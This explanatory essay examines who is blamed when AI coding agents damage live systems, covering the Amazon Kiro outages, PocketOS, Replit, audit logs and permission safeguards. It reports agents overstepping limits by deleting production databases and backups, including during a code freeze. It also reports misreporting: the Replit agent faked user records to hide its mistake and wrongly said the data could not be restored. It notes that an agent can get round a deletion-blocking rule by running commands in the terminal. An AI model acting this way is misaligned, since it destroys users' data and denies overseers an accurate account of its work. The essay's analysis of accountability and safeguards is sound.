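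The two sides also disagree about what changed. Rogelberg, again citing the Financial Times, reports that Treadwell planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, only updated guidance. Roytburg, citing CNBC, describes a plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Perhaps Treadwell proposed a rule that never took effect.

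A sign-off rule might have prevented some outages, but it would also have meant that a senior engineer could be blamed for each AI-assisted change. Whether that was fair would depend on how much time the engineer had to read each change before approving it. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people now rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". In a survey of 1,100 developers described by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project. SonarSource, the company behind the survey, sells a tool for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers check too little.

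### Quinn's charge against Amazon

Corey Quinn, who helps companies reduce their AWS bills and has followed AWS for years, makes the harshest criticism of Amazon's statements. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) accuses Amazon of defending its AI tool at the expense of its engineers' reputations. Quinn describes Amazon as "cutting the humans, mandating the AI", and then blaming people for failing to supervise it. Amazon had laid off roughly 30,000 corporate workers since October, which could leave fewer people to do peer review.

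Quinn's main evidence is that Amazon departed from its usual behavior. After an ordinary outage, AWS posts a terse notice and sometimes a technical summary, and Quinn thinks it is very good at taking responsibility for its failures. Quinn could not remember AWS ever publishing a demand that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. After the newspaper connected outages with AI, Amazon published two such demands in three weeks.

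One could reply that a company disputing a report that AI caused an outage can hardly avoid mentioning the bad permission it thinks was the cause. According to Engadget, Amazon blamed a bug in its own automation software for a bigger outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. A defender could cite this as evidence that Amazon blames its software when the software is at fault. Quinn could answer that this automation was not an AI product that Amazon was trying to sell.

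Quinn also objects to "one of 39 regions" as a measure of the Kiro outage. AWS runs its mainland Chinese cloud separately from its other regions, and Quinn says Cost Explorer failed for all of it. Amazon told CRN that the outage affected one of its two regions there, which is still a much larger share than one in 39.

The charge goes too far in one respect, because Amazon named nobody and the public cannot connect either failure with a particular engineer, although colleagues probably can. But Quinn does show that Amazon chose a label that sounds like individual carelessness, even though its own explanation, a role with the wrong permissions, was compatible with a mistake by almost anyone who managed access. The label deflected blame from Kiro, whether or not Amazon chose it for that reason.

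### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car rental platform. The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and in nine seconds deleted the database and the backups stored with it. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

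Reports differ on how the agent got its access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the agent access to the live system. Crane says that the agent found the token itself, and that he had created the token to add and remove web addresses without knowing it could also delete databases. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found the token, which was stored on the user's machine.

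Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, so each gave complete control over an account. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens limited to one project, but concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

This is close to the fault Amazon described, in which a credential allowed more than someone expected. Amazon called it user error, while Railway said its own design had steered the customer towards the wrong choice and promised to review that design.

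Railway was less generous elsewhere. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied to Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that a few days later he blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and had used an old route into Railway's system. That phrase puts most of the responsibility on the customer, but Railway was responsible for the old route. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay for programs too. Tom's Hardware reads Railway's blog post as an admission of some culpability, which seems right.

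Crane blames Cursor and Railway and accepts very little fault. His strongest point against Cursor is that he was using an expensive model with written rules against destructive actions, much as vendors advise. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. A language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything, so this text, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data. It is better evidence that written rules are no substitute for limited permissions, as Crane also concludes.

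Crane can fairly be criticised over the backups. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a storage volume also deletes its backups, and a business whose customers "literally cannot operate" without its data should probably keep a recent copy with another host. Crane had also contacted lawyers before he wrote the post, so he had a reason to stress what the vendors had done wrong.

Railway held separate disaster backups, and Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Crane's post eventually drew more than 6.8 million views. He runs his own company, so he had no manager to discipline him. He told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day.

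### Replit's apology

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent 12 days building an app with an AI agent. The agent came from Replit, whose platform lets people make software by describing what they want. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted his live database. It also generated fake user records to hide the mistake, according to The Stack.

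The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reported that he tried anyway and recovered the data. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the bad advice.

Within days, on 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised a refund and an inquiry, according to NDTV. Replit began automatically separating each customer's test database from the live one, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. A test version of the separation was soon available without customers having to do anything, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported.

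Masad could have called it user error, since Lemkin had chosen to build a real product with an experimental tool and had believed the agent about the rollback without checking. Another article in The Stack made roughly this criticism, dismissing the affair as a social media storm and suggesting that Lemkin had not read the manual. But Replit had built the system that let an agent working on an app reach the app's live data. Lemkin had not given the agent a powerful credential of his own, and until Replit changed the product, he had no simple way to plan with the agent without risking his live app.

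Masad also had good commercial reasons to apologise. Lemkin was a paying customer with a large audience, and other customers wanted to know whether their own data was safe. Replit and Railway each had a customer who told his side of the story in public before the company had finished giving its own. Amazon, by contrast, was explaining a mistake its own staff had made with its own tool, and they were unlikely to contradict it under their own names.

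### An engineer who blamed himself, and the cases nobody hears about

The engineer Alexey Grigorev blamed himself when an agent destroyed his system. According to Nolan, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. He had made a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, so the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the site's network, its services and a database containing years of course data. AWS support staff helped him recover the data.

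Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent", and that by letting it both plan and carry out the changes he had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion. His case best fits the view that whoever gives a system its access is responsible for what it does. He chose the tool, the permissions and the level of supervision, and we know this from his own account. But his mistake on the laptop was an ordinary one, and a person doing the work by hand might have noticed that the system about to be deleted was the live one.

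There have been many more failures than these. In July, Madden (2026) wrote in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that coding agents "keep wiping production databases". Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents doing damage without an attacker. Madden was introducing a database tool with new protections against these deletions, and Cyera sells data security, so both had an interest in making the problem look common. A count of damage also doesn't show who was blamed for it.

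Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects something worse than a deleted database. Some companies will let agents respond to outages before any human does, which will require giving the agents permission to change live systems on their own. Hochstein thinks the agents will fix many problems but will one day meet one they cannot fix and make it worse. The engineers who arrive late will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may even have to work against agents that are still trying to fix the problem. Hochstein has "no idea" how people will respond to the agents' role afterwards.

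The best-documented cases reveal little about how employers treat engineers. Crane and Grigorev described their own failures and Lemkin was a customer, so none of them had a manager deciding whether to punish them. Employees who lost their jobs over an agent's mistake might stay silent because they signed an agreement not to discuss it or don't want future employers to know. The engineers at Amazon did have managers, but the public does not know their names, who configured the role, what the internal review found, or whether anyone lost a job or a bonus. Amazon's statements are therefore evidence of public blame, but they do not show whether the engineers were punished.

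| Incident | What the AI did | Whose access | Who named a cause, and how soon | What changed | What happened to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a code freeze | Access built into Replit's platform | Replit's chief executive blamed Replit within days | Separate test and live databases; a planning mode | Lemkin recovered his data; Replit promised a refund |
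| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Deleted and rebuilt the environment, according to the Financial Times' sources | An engineer's role, too broad according to Amazon | Amazon blamed user error, publicly after two months | Peer review for production access | Unknown |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Gave an engineer bad advice in one incident | Not stated; the engineer acted on the advice | Amazon blamed user error and its own systems within about a week | New guidance; sign-off rule disputed | Unknown |
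| Grigorev's website, reported March 2026 | Erased the live system and its database | His own | Grigorev blamed himself; timing unclear | Not reported | Recovered his data |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted the live database and its backups | A token the agent found in an unrelated file | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway the next day; Railway blamed the token and its own old system within days | A 48-hour delay on deletions by programs | Crane got his data back and still uses agents |

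## Whether cloud engineers stand where pilots and drivers stood

Nobody outside Amazon knows whether the engineer in the Kiro outage faced consequences for it. But enough is known about how engineers work with agents to compare their control with that of the pilots and drivers in earlier cases. In the table, the pilot is the younger copilot of Flight 447, the safety driver is Vasquez, and the car owners are Riad and McGee. The engineer is an employee who runs an agent under her own credentials.

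| | Airline pilot | Safety driver | Owner of a car with driver assistance | Cloud engineer running an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the system's limits? | Airbus, under regulators' rules | Uber | Tesla, though the owner chose when to switch it on | The engineer, the team that defined her role and the agent's maker, in varying proportions |
| What could the person see? | False speed readings for up to a minute, then a stall warning that stopped and restarted | The road, but no useful alert from the car | The road | Each command, if the agent asks first; otherwise perhaps only the result |
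| How long did they have to act? | 46 seconds before the main stall warning | Two to four seconds, had she been watching | Seconds, had they been watching | Hours or days before the agent starts, but often only seconds afterwards |
| Could they refuse the role? | Not in mid-flight | Probably only by leaving the job | Yes, by driving without it | Depends on her employer |
| Did they have training for it? | Yes, but not for stalls at high altitude | Yes, including for jaywalkers | Only an ordinary driving licence | In software, but not always in supervising agents |
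| What happened to them? | Died; a court convicted Airbus and Air France, which are appealing | A felony conviction and three years' probation | Riad got two years' probation; McGee settled, and a jury put 67% of the fault on him | Usually unknown; one reports a threat of dismissal |

The engineer differs most from the pilot and the driver in how much time she has beforehand. The copilot could not redesign the stall warning before take-off, and Vasquez could not change how Uber's software braked, but an engineer can often spend a morning deciding what an agent is allowed to access. Once the agent starts, she may have no more time to react than they did. The agent at PocketOS deleted everything in nine seconds. It makes sense to judge her mainly on what she did before the agent started, provided she had the authority to set its limits.

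Whether cloud engineers are in the same position as the pilots and drivers depends on how much control they have over the agent. An engineer who works alone, like Grigorev, sets all the limits himself. He had even more control than a Tesla owner, who can switch Autopilot off but cannot change what it does. An employee whose company supplies the agent, the role and a usage target is in a position more like Vasquez's. Uber designed the car and gave her the job of catching its mistakes.

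### Approving work that somebody else did

An agent can do damage much faster than a person can follow. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case in which Claude Code deleted more than 450 files a second. The engineer's best chance to intervene is usually when the agent stops and asks for approval.

Many engineers don't use that chance carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. In one respect, actions need closer review than code, because an engineer can reread code tomorrow, but a command to delete something takes effect at once and may leave no trace in the code.

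Developers who were aware of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others did. Perhaps the heaviest users of agents both hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve. The survey can't establish whether this is the reason, because it relied on volunteers' self-reports and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample.

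Most of these developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. This fits the research on pilots, in which people monitored reliable machines poorly when they had other work to do. However, Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have learnt the skill of watching for signs of trouble instead of reading every request, but this doesn't help when a deletion takes nine seconds.

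Engineers also don't share the reviewing equally. Nolan describes a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. If a company makes senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes, the engineers who already spend the most time fixing AI output will also have to answer for those changes.

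Cursor users may be held responsible for reviews that software carried out. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, but Farrag and Saber found that its documentation describes a product that does the evaluation itself and records the result as an approval. Users have some control because they decide whether to turn this on, but an investigator would learn very little from the approval about what a user had checked.

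### Whether engineers can say no

An engineer who distrusts an agent could decline to use it or give it less freedom, and engineers do seem to do this when they can. In a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, also cited by Wu and colleagues, people accepted less autonomy from AI in tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. This supports the argument that responsibility makes people careful.

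A usage target like Amazon's creates pressure in the opposite direction, and engineers may find it hard to object. *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu and Collins, 2026) reports interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. The engineers knew AI could do harm but had little power to act on their concerns, partly because their leaders rewarded speed over rigour. One thought all the concerns were valid but said, "I think none of them get raised."

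The interviews covered ethics in AI development generally, and an engineer may find it easier to ask for a narrower role than to object to a product. But she may not ask if doing so means missing a deadline.

### How an agent's action gets an engineer's name

After an outage, investigators often start with logs such as AWS's CloudTrail, which record each request to a company's systems. Suppose Priya asks an agent on her laptop to fix the billing page, and the agent deletes a database.

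1. That morning, Priya signed in and took on a role called Developer. AWS gave her laptop temporary credentials for a session with her name on it.
2. The agent decides to delete the database and runs the command in her terminal. The command-line program finds her credentials and signs the request with them.
3. AWS checks whether the Developer role has permission to delete databases. It does, so AWS deletes the database.
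4. CloudTrail records the time, the action, the role and Priya's session. Nothing in the request distinguished the agent from her, so the entry looks just as it would if she had typed the command.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this a "black hole for accountability and forensics". An existing feature of the logs could make it worse for Priya. AWS lets companies attach a person's user name to actions taken under a role, so that when several engineers share the role, investigators can quickly find out who was using it. When an agent uses the role under Priya's name, that record ties the deletion more firmly to her.

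AWS also runs a server that agents can send their requests through. In AWS's sample log entry for such a request, the session is still the developer's, but another field contains the server's name, so a reader can tell that the request came through an agent. The server's name is missing if the agent runs a command in the terminal instead, as coding agents can. A company must also switch on the type of logging that captures these entries.

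Giving the agent a separate identity would solve more of the problem. The agent would sign requests with its own credentials, which could name the person it was working for. The entry would then show that Priya had authorised the agent and that the agent had deleted the database. Her company could forbid the agent's deletions without forbidding hers, and cut off its access while she repaired the damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends such identities, with expiring credentials that are limited in scope and that the agent cannot pass on.

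But an agent with its own name and administrator permissions can delete just as much. The entry would not show who chose those permissions or whether Priya understood what she was approving.

Many organisations do not give agents separate identities. In a survey described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 36% of organisations gave agents a dedicated identity, 43% used shared accounts, and 31% let agents act under a person's identity, with some doing more than one of these. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, commissioned the survey.

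In a careful inquiry, the log is only a starting point. Priya can explain that an agent was running, and the agent may have kept its own history of the session. Amazon evidently knew that its engineers were using Kiro. The missing marker matters more if the inquiry happens months later, or if a manager wants a quick answer, because Priya then has to prove that she did not type a command recorded under her name.

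### Setting limits before the agent starts

The best argument against comparing engineers with pilots is that engineers have time to take precautions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should exercise much of their control over an agent before it starts work. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only the overall results may reveal harm too late. So the person in charge should specify in advance what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't cover a situation, and when it must stop and ask.

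On their account, that person is answerable for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. Being answerable is weaker than being to blame. Priya would owe her colleagues an explanation, and a good one might clear her.

Baum and colleagues also give an example of how hard it can be to set the right limits. An agent manages email for a professor who leads a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of her students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. She would object if she noticed the pattern, but she might not have thought to make a rule against it beforehand.

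Deletion is much easier to guard against, because everyone knows it is dangerous and a company can block it with one rule. An engineer has a better excuse if the agent makes fifty small changes that are each sensible but together break a service.

The engineer also has a better excuse if every role she can choose from is too broad. Kashif Nazir, a technical architect at the software company Cloudhouse, said in LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) that agents are receiving permissions "no one properly thought through". That could equally describe a careless engineer or a company where each team assumed that another had thought the permissions through.

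### Prosecutions, lawsuits and threats of dismissal

No named engineer is known to have been prosecuted or sued over what an AI agent did with their credentials. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since such a lawsuit could settle quietly or go unnoticed.

The closest precedent may be a case without AI. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. Five years later, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank managed its main supplier properly. As a senior executive, he had a personal duty under banking rules that ordinary engineers don't have. But his case shows that an individual can be fined over an outage when the law has made that person responsible in advance.

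The lack of cases against engineers probably has more to do with the kind of harm involved than with leniency. Vasquez faced a homicide charge because somebody died, whereas accidentally deleting an employer's database is rarely a crime. A customer who loses money will usually sue the company rather than the engineer. If an agent wiped a hospital's records and a patient died, prosecutors might take more interest in the engineer.

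An employer can punish someone without going to court. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes messages from a senior engineer in Silicon Valley. In January, the engineer thought Claude Code had cut a week's task to two days. Later he wrote that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He said code he hadn't written was "famously hard" to understand, and that people easily skipped review when they were all trying to "10x" their speed.

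This is one unnamed engineer's account, and his boss might tell the story differently. The engineer had not lost his job, and the crashes came from faulty code, not from an agent using his credentials. Still, his account suggests that at least one employer holds an individual responsible for failures of AI-written code, even though blameless review is customary in the industry. Amazon has an internal process for learning from incidents, called Correction of Error, but did not call it blameless in its statement on Kiro. The Stack notes that only about one full account a year becomes public, so outsiders can rarely see how a review treated the people involved.

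Newport does not report enough to judge whether the threat was fair. If the engineer's colleagues worked at the same pace and still checked their code, he probably deserved a warning, but if his boss had set a pace that left no time for checking, the boss was threatening him for doing what the job required. The engineer has gone back to writing most of his code by hand. People who favor holding engineers responsible could point out that the threat made him more careful, though his employer also lost much of the speed that had made the tool attractive.

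### The Kiro outage, person by person

In a report on rescue drones, Longo warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation specifies what each role is accountable for. Amazon's phrase "user error" leaves this unclear, because at least four groups could have contributed to the outage.

The engineer who ran Kiro came closest to the position of the pilots and drivers. She was dealing with a minor bug, so she probably had time to think about permissions before she started. But according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon added staff training afterwards, which suggests that engineers had not had enough.

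Whoever defined the role also had time, and may have been under even less pressure. They may have designed it for people, years before anyone at Amazon had an AI agent, which would make their mistake easier to forgive. But according to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. If so, whoever adopted that policy made a much bigger decision than the engineer did. The newspaper also reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

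Amazon told The Stack that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take". This makes the user responsible for the settings, but Kiro's designers chose the defaults. They also decided when Kiro requests approval and what the engineer sees, including the wording of the request.

The managers who promoted Kiro were furthest from the failure. They had months to consider what might go wrong, and could have included time for precautions in the usage target. A senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable", so the managers could probably have foreseen them too, although Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

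A few missing facts would do most to settle how much of this the engineer should answer for:

| Missing fact | Would count against the engineer | Would count in her favour |
|---|---|---|
| How she got the role | She chose it over a narrower one | It was the only role available for the task |
| What she knew about it | She knew that it allowed deletion | Its name or description suggested that it did not |
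| What Kiro asked | She approved a clear request to delete a live environment, or turned requests off | Her version did not ask, or the request was vague |
| Why nobody else checked | She avoided a check that applied to her | Amazon required no check |
| Why she used Kiro | She preferred it | Her manager expected it |

Amazon's disclosures slightly favour the engineer, because they point more to a misunderstanding about the role than to recklessness, and because only the company could introduce the main remedy. She was a moral crumple zone if she had no narrower role and saw no clear request, but "user error" was a fair description if she chose a powerful role for convenience and switched off the requests.

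### Giving engineers control to match the blame

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Developers seem to want those means, because when Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

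Companies can start by giving the agent only the access its task requires. AWS recommends giving agents narrower roles than people. A security team can also cap such a role with a permission boundary. The agent then gets only the permissions that both the role and the boundary allow, so a careless engineer cannot widen the role past the boundary. But she might lend the agent her own role instead, and a boundary strict enough to make that safe would also hinder her own work. This is a vendor's advice, and AWS does not report how many outages it has prevented.

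Blocking destructive commands is a narrower safeguard. AWS's guidance includes a rule that blocks deletions sent through its agent server but still lets the engineer delete things directly. The agent could get around this rule by running the command in the terminal, so it is safer to give it a role that cannot delete anything. If a task requires deletion, a delay may work better, like the 48-hour one Railway now applies to deletions by programs as well as people.

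Backups determine how much damage a mistake does. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back, which probably made it easier for everyone to be generous in assigning blame. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a less lucky case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and the backups restored only part of the data. At least one copy also has to be stored where the agent's credentials give no access, and few engineers can arrange that for a whole company on their own.

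The remaining arrangement is a better record of what the reviewer saw. Providers tell users in their terms to check an agent's output, but Farrag and Saber found no mechanism in the documentation they collected for recording whether users had done so. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that somebody submitted a review but not whether it approved the change. Even a recorded approval does not show what the reviewer understood. AWS says its agent server's log contains an exact copy of each request the agent sent, but the engineer may have seen something different on screen.

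A fairer record would include the request as the engineer saw it, any warning attached, and how many other requests she had to handle that day. It could hurt her, for example by showing that she approved a deletion after two seconds. But it might also show that this was her two-hundredth request that day, in which case her manager would have to explain her workload.
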